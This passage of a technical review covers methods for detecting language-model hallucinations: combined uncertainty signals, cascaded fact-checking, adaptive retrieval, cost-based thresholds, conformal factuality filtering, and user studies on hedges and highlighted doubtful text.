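| SelfCheckGPT | 0.783 | 0.750 |
| BSDetector | 0.776 | 0.749 |
| Candidates and "None of the above", one reply | 0.771 | 0.817 |

DiNCo and SteerConf clearly beat pure sampling, but neither did much better than asking for probabilities five times and averaging them. On GPT-5-mini, a single well-designed request did at least as well as every combination. SteerConf made GPT-5-mini badly underconfident, with a calibration error of 0.44 on CoQA, probably because the model reacted too strongly to the most cautious prompt. The test may understate DiNCo's performance, because Wang and Zhang obtained all the candidates and their confidences from one prompt, whereas the original method queries the model about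 each candidate independently.

### A classifier trained on several scores

A developer with labelled answers can use them to set the weights. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) used labelled answers to tune a weighted average of several scores, and the average usually outperformed the individual scores. They tested only short answers, and the training and test questions came from the same dataset.

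Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, extended the test to four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) and nine datasets. Five datasets contain short-answer questions on mathematics, facts and reading comprehension, two contain programming problems, and two contain prompts for long texts about rivers and edible mushrooms, which the researchers scored claim by claim. For short answers and code, the inputs included token probabilities, agreement between ten samples, and the model's ratings of its own answers. For long texts, the inputs were the self-ratings and measures of how well each claim connects to the sampled answers.

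Four kinds of classifier were trained: logistic regression, a weighted average and two methods based on decision trees. With the two programming sets merged, there were 32 combinations of model and dataset. The best classifier had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of them. It also had the lowest calibration error in 29, and that error never exceeded 0.06.

The gains were consistent but modest, at 0.01 to 0.02 on code and an average of 0.03 on short answers. Chauhan and colleagues chose the best single score using the test results, which a developer could not do, and this favours the single scores in the comparison. But they appear to have picked the best of the four classifiers in the same way, which offsets some of that advantage.

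The classifiers need few labels. Logistic regression and the weighted average often stopped improving after 100 to 200 labelled answers, while the tree-based methods usually needed 300 to 500. Chauhan and colleagues point out that a developer needs labels anyway to find out which single score works best, so training a classifier on them takes almost no extra work. This is true of the labelling, but the full classifier also needs ten samples and a self-rating for every new answer.

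The short-answer results show how much each kind of access contributes. The AUROCs are averages over the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

| Signals available | Best single score | Best classifier | Classifier ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of one answer | 0.72 | 0.73 | 11 of 20 |
| Text only | 0.76 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| All signals | 0.79 | 0.82 | 18 of 20 |

Combining six scores from the same token probabilities barely helped, as expected, since such scores tend to fail on the same answers. Chauhan and colleagues call the text-only classifier nearly as effective as the full one, which is true by number of wins but not by average AUROC, where it was 0.03 lower. That difference is as large as the gain from combining signals. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on one set of mathematics problems, the text-only classifier's AUROC was 0.785, compared with 0.902 for the full one.

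They also trained each classifier on one dataset and tested it on another of the same kind, such as two sets of mathematics problems. The transferred classifier beat the best single score in 23 of 28 tests, tied in 2 and lost in 3. Its AUROC was at most 0.03 lower than that of a classifier trained on the target dataset. They didn't test transfer from mathematics to factual questions, or from one model to another. Agnimo and colleagues found that rankings of signals barely agree between tasks, which is a reason to expect larger drops there.

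### Why another study found smaller benefits

Pawar and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion after comparing their "stacked" classifier with other families of methods in 26 combinations of model and dataset. The classifier uses logistic regression to combine token features from all the samples with measures of disagreement in meaning.

| Family | Led or tied for the lead |
|---|---|
| Stacked classifier | 11 |
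| CoCoA | 7 |
| TopK | 5 |
| Gated classifier | 3 |
| Semantic or spectral entropy | 1 |

No method was best in every case. On GPT-5.4, the newest model, methods that need no training led or tied on six of the seven datasets. The stacked classifier was more dependable than its 11 wins suggest, since its best version was within 0.05 of the leader in 20 of the 26 cases. But it had more chances to come close than TopK did, because it had three versions and TopK had one.

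The two studies conflict less than their headline counts suggest. Pawar and colleagues compared the classifier with CoCoA and TopK as other ways of combining signals, whereas Chauhan and colleagues counted CoCoA among the single scores, where it never came first. Pawar and colleagues also had at most 200 labelled questions per dataset, and their classifier didn't use the model's ratings of its own answers. On every dataset, the top method's margin of error overlapped with that of at least one other method. For a developer with a few hundred labels, a simple classifier is the best starting point, with CoCoA as a baseline to beat.

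The "gated" classifier uses an entropy score when the samples form several groups and a classifier based on token probabilities when they form only one. On GPT-5.4's financial summaries, its AUROC was 0.41, worse than guessing. One weakness is that it ranks scores from two different scales together. For example, a question whose samples split nine to one has an entropy of 0.33, so it would rank as safer than a question whose samples all agree but whose predicted probability of error is 0.5. A developer who switches between signals should first convert both to calibrated probabilities.

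A developer who has only examples of correct answers can use the multiple-testing method of Li and colleagues. For each signal, it estimates how often correct answers score at least as high as the new answer. If 9 of 1,000 correct answers do, the result is (9 + 1) / (1,000 + 1), or about 0.01. The method flags the answer if one signal is extremely unusual or several are moderately unusual, with cut-offs that limit how often it flags correct answers. Averaged over all their tests, the combination had an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.875 for the best single signal and 0.872 for simple averaging. On Qwen3-4B, however, some signals were so poor that the combination did worse than two of its components.

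### A cascade with two stages

Computing every signal for every answer is wasteful if the most expensive one is a web search. In a cascade, cheap signals give a first estimate of the risk, and only answers above a threshold go to the fact-checking backend. Suppose logistic regression has produced this formula, with invented weights:

log-odds of an error = −2 + 1.5 × token doubt + 2 × scaled entropy

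Token doubt is 1 minus the probability of the token containing the fact. For "1931", token doubt is 0.40. Scaled entropy is the semantic entropy divided by its maximum for ten samples, or 0.90 / 2.30 = 0.39. The log-odds are −2 + 0.60 + 0.78 = −0.62, which corresponds to a 35% risk of error. If the system checks every answer with a risk above 20%, it sends this one to the backend.

The backend then searches for evidence and returns a score for lack of support, from 0 for full support to 1 for none. A second formula includes this score:

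log-odds of an error = −3 + 1.5 × token doubt + 2 × scaled entropy + 2.5 × lack of support

If the lack of support is 0.8, the log-odds are −3 + 0.60 + 0.78 + 2.00 = 0.38, and the risk rises to 59%. If the backend had found full support, the risk would have fallen to 17%. The developer should fit the second formula on answers that the first stage would send to the backend, because it will score only those.

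### Searching only when the model is uncertain

Several systems use the same idea to decide when to retrieve documents. Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, compared 35 ways of making this decision, 27 of them based on ordinary uncertainty signals. They used Llama 3.1 8B and 500 questions from each of six datasets. A system first answers without documents, and if the signal is too high, it retrieves passages and answers again. The table gives the share of responses that contain the correct answer when the signal is the highest token entropy.

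| Questions | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Retrieve when uncertain | Retrievals per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 65.0% | 0.22 |
| Natural Questions (real Google queries) | 44.6% | 49.6% | 50.6% | 0.73 |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 1.00 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 37.6% | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.4% | 0.99 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 1.00 |

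On trivia, the system avoided 78% of the retrievals and was slightly more accurate than either fixed policy, because unnecessary documents sometimes led the model to wrong answers on questions it would have answered correctly without them. On the last four datasets, the model could rarely answer correctly without documents, so the system retrieved them nearly every time. It also ran the model twice per question, so it used more compute there than always retrieving would have. A developer should therefore measure how often the model answers correctly without documents before building such a system.

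More elaborate triggers were not worth the extra computation. One method that compares answers across languages and models made about 53 model calls and 7 retrievals per trivia question and scored 65.6%. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also calculated the results of an ideal trigger, which retrieves only when the model can't answer correctly without retrieval. All the real signals were less accurate and less efficient than this ideal.

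*FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to fact-checking. Its checker reads a claim and either gives a verdict from its own knowledge or writes a search query, and it repeats this choice after each search, up to a limit. Compared with other fact-checking systems, FIRE performed slightly better and cut the cost of model calls by an average factor of 7.6 and the cost of searches by 16.5.

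With GPT-4o-mini, FIRE spent $0.44 on searches for 631 claims. At the stated price, that is about 420 searches, or two for every three claims, compared with SAFE's default of five per claim. But FIRE missed 26% of the false claims, and 39% of the claims it rejected were true. With the stronger o1-preview, it did only slightly better, although the model calls cost 766 times as much. Xie and colleagues removed claims labelled "not supported" from two of the four datasets, so the tests contain fewer of the claims for which evidence is hardest to find.

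In FIRE, the checker's confidence determines whether it searches, so a checker that shares the original model's mistake can approve it without searching. Xie and colleagues noticed overconfidence and tried requiring at least one or two searches per claim. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that forcing additional searches in FIRE raised the cost without improving accuracy.

Newer systems use more than one measure of doubt:

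- *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (2026) first checks each fact against a supplied document and searches the web only if the score falls in an uncertain middle band. If the web contradicts the document, the system abstains.
- *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) measures both the probability of the checker's verdict and whether its reasoning survives a challenge. A confident verdict with unstable reasoning still leads to a search, which closes part of the gap that FIRE leaves.

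Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop or Clarify?* that uncertainty doesn't indicate whether a search will help. Suppose two claims each have a 35% risk of error. One is the bridge's opening date, which a search has an 80% chance of settling, and the other is the engineer's private reason for choosing steel, which a search has a 5% chance of settling. A search would expose an error in the date 28% of the time, but an error in the reason less than 2% of the time. The paper's system estimates this benefit from earlier cases and seeks more evidence only when the expected gain outweighs the effort of getting it. It had higher average accuracy than the comparison methods on three datasets, although the result on the smallest was inconclusive.

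The quality of the search limits all these systems. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested a checker like FIRE that could request a second search, which it did for 25% to 31% of claims. With this option, accuracy rose from 38% to 48% on 63 claims from the AVeriTeC benchmark (six more correct verdicts) and fell from 60% to 56% on 55 claims about climate (two fewer). These changes are too small to be firm evidence about the second search. Supplying the right documents had a much larger effect, with the same model reaching 87% on the AVeriTeC claims and 71% on the climate claims.

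### Errors that a cascade never checks

A cascade skips the answers that look safest, including errors the model makes with high certainty. In the first invented formula, an answer with no token doubt and no disagreement has log-odds of −2, or a 12% risk. That is below the 20% threshold, so the system never checks it, even if the model gives the same wrong year every time. Lowering the threshold below 12% would send every answer to the backend. No threshold can separate these errors from correct answers with the same scores.

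Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. The first stage of the cascade sends 200 answers to the backend, including 60 of the wrong ones, and the backend detects 80% of the errors it checks. The cascade therefore catches 48 errors. Sending all 1,000 answers to the backend would catch 80, so the cascade makes 800 fewer checks but misses 32 more errors.

If a developer measures errors only among checked answers, or retrains the classifier only on those answers, the data will not include the confident errors that went unchecked. A random audit corrects this by sending some answers to be checked whatever their score. In the example, 40 of the 800 unchecked answers are wrong, or 5%. An audit of 300 answers drawn at random from a large pool of unchecked answers with the same error rate would find about 15 errors, for an estimated error rate of 5% with a margin of about 2.5 percentage points. People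 should check at least part of the audit sample, because a backend that misses a fifth of the errors would lower the estimate to 4%.

An audit measures errors but catches few of them. If the system checks a random 5% of the answers it would otherwise skip, about 95% of the confident errors still reach users. Bouchard and Chauhan also argue that reviewing a random subset is unlikely to be enough in high-risk uses.

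Choosing some checks by topic can catch more errors than choosing them all at random. Suppose 100 of the 800 unchecked answers concern dates and designers of minor structures, and contain 20 of the 40 errors. Checking those 100 would catch 16 errors, while checking 100 at random would catch 4. The audit can show which topics have high error rates, and the developer can add topics where even a rare error would be serious, such as drug doses or legal citations. The system should check answers on all these topics, however certain the model appears.

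The choice of topics should also depend on where searching improves the verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* reports that a web-search agent improved verdicts on political claims but not on claims derived from Wikipedia. A developer can test whether searching helps on each topic by running the backend on a labelled sample with and without it.

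## Setting the threshold and handling flagged answers

An audit can estimate how many errors a threshold lets through. Whether that number is acceptable depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and how many flagged answers people can review.

### A threshold from costs and capacity

Let M be the extra cost of showing a wrong answer instead of flagging it, and F the extra cost of flagging a right answer instead of showing it. If an answer has a probability r of being wrong, flagging it saves r × M on average and costs (1 − r) × F. The system should flag the answer when the saving is larger than the cost, which gives a simple rule:

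flag if r > F / (F + M)

Suppose a company answers 1,000 questions a day. A missed error costs it $20 and a false alarm $2, so the threshold is 2/22, or about 9%. Suppose also that 600 answers have a 2% risk of being wrong, 200 have 8%, 100 have 20%, 60 have 40% and 40 have 70%, so about 100 answers a day are wrong.

| Flag answers with a risk of at least | Flags | Errors caught | False alarms | Errors missed | Daily cost |
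|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40 | 28 | 12 | 72 | $1,464 |
| 40% | 100 | 52 | 48 | 48 | $1,056 |
| 20% | 200 | 72 | 128 | 28 | $816 |
| 8% | 400 | 88 | 312 | 12 | $864 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 0 | $1,800 |

The cost is lowest when the system flags the three riskiest groups, as the formula predicts. But if reviewers can handle only 100 answers a day, the threshold has to rise to 40%, which costs the company another $240 a day.

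The formula works only if r is calibrated. If it isn't, a developer can calculate the total cost at each possible threshold on labelled answers, as in the table, and confirm the choice on a second set. If a wrong drug dose costs $2,000, the formula's threshold falls to 0.1%, which supports checking every answer on such topics.

Many companies can't estimate what an error costs them, but they can limit the share of correct answers they flag. Pawar and colleagues compare detection methods at limits from 1% to 15%. In the table, flagging 100 answers means flagging 5% of the correct ones, and flagging 200 means flagging 14%. A threshold chosen this way is imprecise when the labelled set is small. If a developer has 100 correct answers and sets the threshold to flag five of them, the actual false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 10%.

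### How conformal filtering works

Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that allows for this imprecision and guarantees an average error rate. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied it to the claims in a model's answer. The developer sets a target, such as at most 10% of answers containing a false claim, and the system removes doubtful claims to meet it. With 99 labelled examples, the procedure is as follows:

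1. Collect 99 questions of the kind the system will receive. Have the model answer them, split each answer into claims, and have people label every claim as true or false.
2. Give each claim a confidence score, such as the share of five other sampled answers that contain it.
3. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that would remove every false claim. This is the highest score of any false claim in the answer.
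4. Sort the 99 thresholds and take the 90th smallest.
5. In each new answer, keep only the claims that score above this threshold, and merge them into readable text.

Suppose the answer about Aldermoor Bridge is one of the 99 examples. The designer appears in all five samples, the false opening date in three, and the claim about the first steel bridge in two. The date is the highest-scoring false claim, so its score of 0.6 is this answer's threshold. If the 90th smallest of the 99 thresholds is 0.8, the system keeps only claims that appear in all five samples.

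The developer takes the 90th smallest threshold because a new question from the same source would add a hundredth, which is equally likely to fall at any place in the order. The new threshold therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest of the original 99, in which case the filter removes all the false claims in the new answer. In general, with n examples and a target error rate α, the developer takes the threshold at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. A 1% target requires at least 99 examples, and with exactly 99 the developer must take the largest threshold.

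Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three sets. The results are approximate.

| Questions | Answers without a false claim, before | After filtering | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25% | 80% | Half |
| Google queries | 75% | 90% | A quarter |
| Mathematics problems | 75% | 90% | A tenth |

The filtered biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, for example, omits his birth date and award nominations but still describes his career. Deleting claims does more damage when they depend on one another, because a mathematical solution with a missing step may no longer reach an answer. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) presents a method that instead favours whole answers whose claims have high combined scores, and lets the system abstain. It reports that this produces more useful output than filtering,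 especially when claims depend strongly on one another.

### What the guarantee covers

The 90% is an average over possible sets of labelled examples and over new questions from the same source. A developer has only one set, and a threshold chosen using 99 examples could easily leave anywhere from 83% to 95% of filtered answers without a false claim.

The average can also hide a group of questions on which the filter does badly. Suppose 80% of questions are about famous bridges and 20% about obscure ones. If filtered answers are free of false claims 97.5% of the time for famous bridges but only 60% of the time for obscure ones, the overall figure is 90%.

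The guarantee also depends on how people label the claims. Mohri and Hashimoto labeled subjective statements as correct, so the claim that Aldermoor Bridge is the county's most beautiful would count as correct.

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success too. Suppose the filter empties 40% of the answers, and 90% of all answers, including the empty ones, are free of false claims. Then only 83% of the answers that still have text are free of false claims. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore measure both how often any text remains and how often that text is free of errors. They gave open models the documents needed to write biographies, answer Google queries and solve mathematics problems. When they set strict targets, the filter left many answers empty and removed most of the true claims along with the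 false ones.

They also tested what happens when the labelled examples don't match the answers being filtered. When they applied the threshold from GPT-4's answers to those of a small Qwen3 model, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. Some entailment-based scores still met the target for Qwen3, but they removed many more true claims and were less dependable for other models.

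In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones, and the share of error-free answers dropped sharply. Adding false claims to the labelled examples too brought that share back to the target, but the filter then removed every claim from far more answers. The test is severe, because they kept only false claims that a model rated as ones it might have written itself. It still shows that a conformal method can't make up for a score that doesn't separate true claims from false ones.

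The guarantee can fail even when the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four datasets, changing the sampling temperature or the numerical precision of the models' weights after setting the threshold. Tests that kept the original settings substantially overstated how reliable the systems would be after such a change. A developer should therefore collect new scores and reset the threshold whenever the model, its settings or the mix of questions changes.

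### What a system can do with a flagged answer

Removing a claim is one of several possible responses to a flag.

| Response | On the bridge question | Works best when | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | "I don't know when it opened" | An error would be serious and the user can ask elsewhere | The system also withholds right answers |
| Hedge | "I'm not sure, but it may have opened in 1931" | The user can check the answer | The user may ignore the hedge |
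| Search again | A new answer with a source | Someone has published the fact | Searching takes time, and the source may be wrong |
| Mark doubtful words | "1931" in red | A long answer contains a few doubtful facts | The unmarked text may look verified |
| Send to a person | A delayed answer | Serious cases are few | Reviewers have limited time |

A system can set a separate threshold for each way of handling a flagged answer. In the worked example, people can review only the 100 riskiest answers, but the next 100, with a 20% risk, are also worth acting on. The system could search for evidence on these answers and add a hedge if it finds none.

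Abstaining has an advantage over showing a doubtful guess, because a guess can discourage users from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions, chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong, and could always decline to answer. Access to that advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to decline. People with access were right about a third as often as people without it, but almost twice as confident. The effect shrank but didn't disappear when people were paid for accuracy and penalized for errors. Because the advice was always wrong, the experiments don't measure whether AI helps overall, but they do test the kind of answer that a system should withhold.

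### Whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones

Hedging and human review both rely on people's judgement, which is poor when all they have is the model's text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right after reading its explanation. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o-mini answered trivia questions. The models' confidence, taken from token probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for people's estimates. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects, so a specialist reviewer should do better, but even a specialist will need to see the evidence or the competing answers beside the flagged text.

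Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations of different lengths that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The wording strongly affected people's confidence in the answers. Longer explanations also increased people's confidence but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved people's estimates. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the responses in which the wording happened to match, so no participant used a system that hedged accurately throughout. The better estimates also did not lead to better answers. A person who learns that an answer is doubtful still needs a way to find the right one. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right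 on 39% of those questions.

### Experiments with hedges

In an experiment reported in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants answered difficult yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. They could also consult other sources. When the search engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. In an exploratory analysis, the gain appeared to come from less reliance on wrong answers, though participants still relied on them to some extent. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

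The researchers added hedges to right and wrong answers at random, so the gain did not depend on the hedges showing which answers were likely to be wrong. A system that hedged mainly wrong answers might help people more. Microsoft includes first-person hedges in its design guidance, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with their own users.

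A system can also show users why it is unsure. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. A system that has already sampled ten answers could display the conflict: "Six attempts gave 1931, but three gave 1913."

A percentage is harder to interpret. *When Should I Trust This?* (Augenstein, 2026) combined interviews and a survey with an experiment on 5,151 people, using questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Confidence indicators changed how accurate people thought an answer was, but people disagreed about what an AI's confidence meant. "Six in ten answers with this score are right" would be clearer than "60% confident", if the developer has checked the calibration. The indicators' effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. In ordinary use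 people often never find out, so they may act on their first impression.

### Experiments with highlighted text

Highlighting worked well in an experiment described in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), in which 120 people used a search tool based on GPT-3 to compare pairs of cars by the ratio of cargo space to length. One group saw numbers in red if their token probability was 50% or less, a second group also saw the other numbers in green, and a third saw plain text. In the last task, the tool's first reply usually contained a wrong measurement with a low probability. In that task, 26% of people who saw plain text chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red marks and 58% of those who saw both colours.

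The highlighting helped because more people asked follow-up questions. Among participants who had put the whole comparison into one query, 15 of 31 with highlighting asked a useful follow-up question in the last task, compared with 2 of 19 without it. But the researchers had set up the experiment so that the signal caught the error and a second query could correct it. They gave the model the right measurements for every query except the first one in that task. The result therefore shows how highlighting can help when the signal is accurate and the evidence is easy to find.

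Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested less favourable conditions in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. Their 192 participants each answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of GPT-4o-mini, which was wrong on half of them. One group saw no uncertainty information, while the others saw either a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or words shaded by token probability. The researchers did not select answers on which these signals worked well.

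None of the three displays improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group. Shading words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73% overall, and from 52% to 57% when the model was wrong. Scores for each step made people check less often. They clicked on a source for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the detailed display let people judge reliability without outside sources. If so, the display gave them false reassurance, because their answers were no more accurate.

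The results probably differ from those of the car experiment because the signals differed in quality. In the car experiment, a low probability marked the wrong number, but a medical answer can be wrong even when the model gives every word a high probability. The tasks also differed, so the two studies can't settle the question. A developer should at least confirm that a signal finds the wrong words before displaying it word by word.

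Tools for checking an answer may encourage doubt more than shading does. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was wrong. Verification tools made them more sceptical. Evidence can also help people trust right answers. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), people with web search results were more confident in their ratings of accurate answers than people without them.

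### Too many flags and too much trust in the rest

False alarms leave less time for checking the flagged answers that are actually wrong. Suppose the company in the worked case has one reviewer, who works eight hours a day. The reviewer can spend nearly five minutes on each answer if 100 are flagged, but just over one minute if 400 are. If the reviewer recognizes 90% of the errors in five minutes but only 50% in one, the 100 flags lead to 47 corrections and the 400 flags to 44. The lower threshold, which produces the 400 flags, therefore leads to fewer corrections even though it flags more errors.

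Users may also stop noticing flags that are usually wrong. An experiment with three car comparisons or eight medical questions is too short to test this. A developer can watch for it in a product by tracking whether users open the evidence behind flags less often over the following weeks.

The opposite danger is that readers treat unflagged text as verified. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that readers take plain statements as confident, which may lead them to overestimate an answer's reliability. Flags elsewhere on the page could make this worse, since readers may assume the system would have flagged any problem.

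Weak flags can then do more harm than good. Suppose that, without flags, users check 20% of the 1,000 answers and find every error in those they check, so they miss 80 of the 100 errors. If the system flags 52 of the errors and users check only the flagged answers, they miss 48. If it flags only 15, they miss 85, which is more than with no flags.

A product can reduce this risk by distinguishing text it has checked from text it has not flagged. In the car experiment, green meant only that the model had given a number a probability above 50%, so a confident error would also have been green. A safer design reserves green for claims with supporting evidence and labels the rest "not checked".
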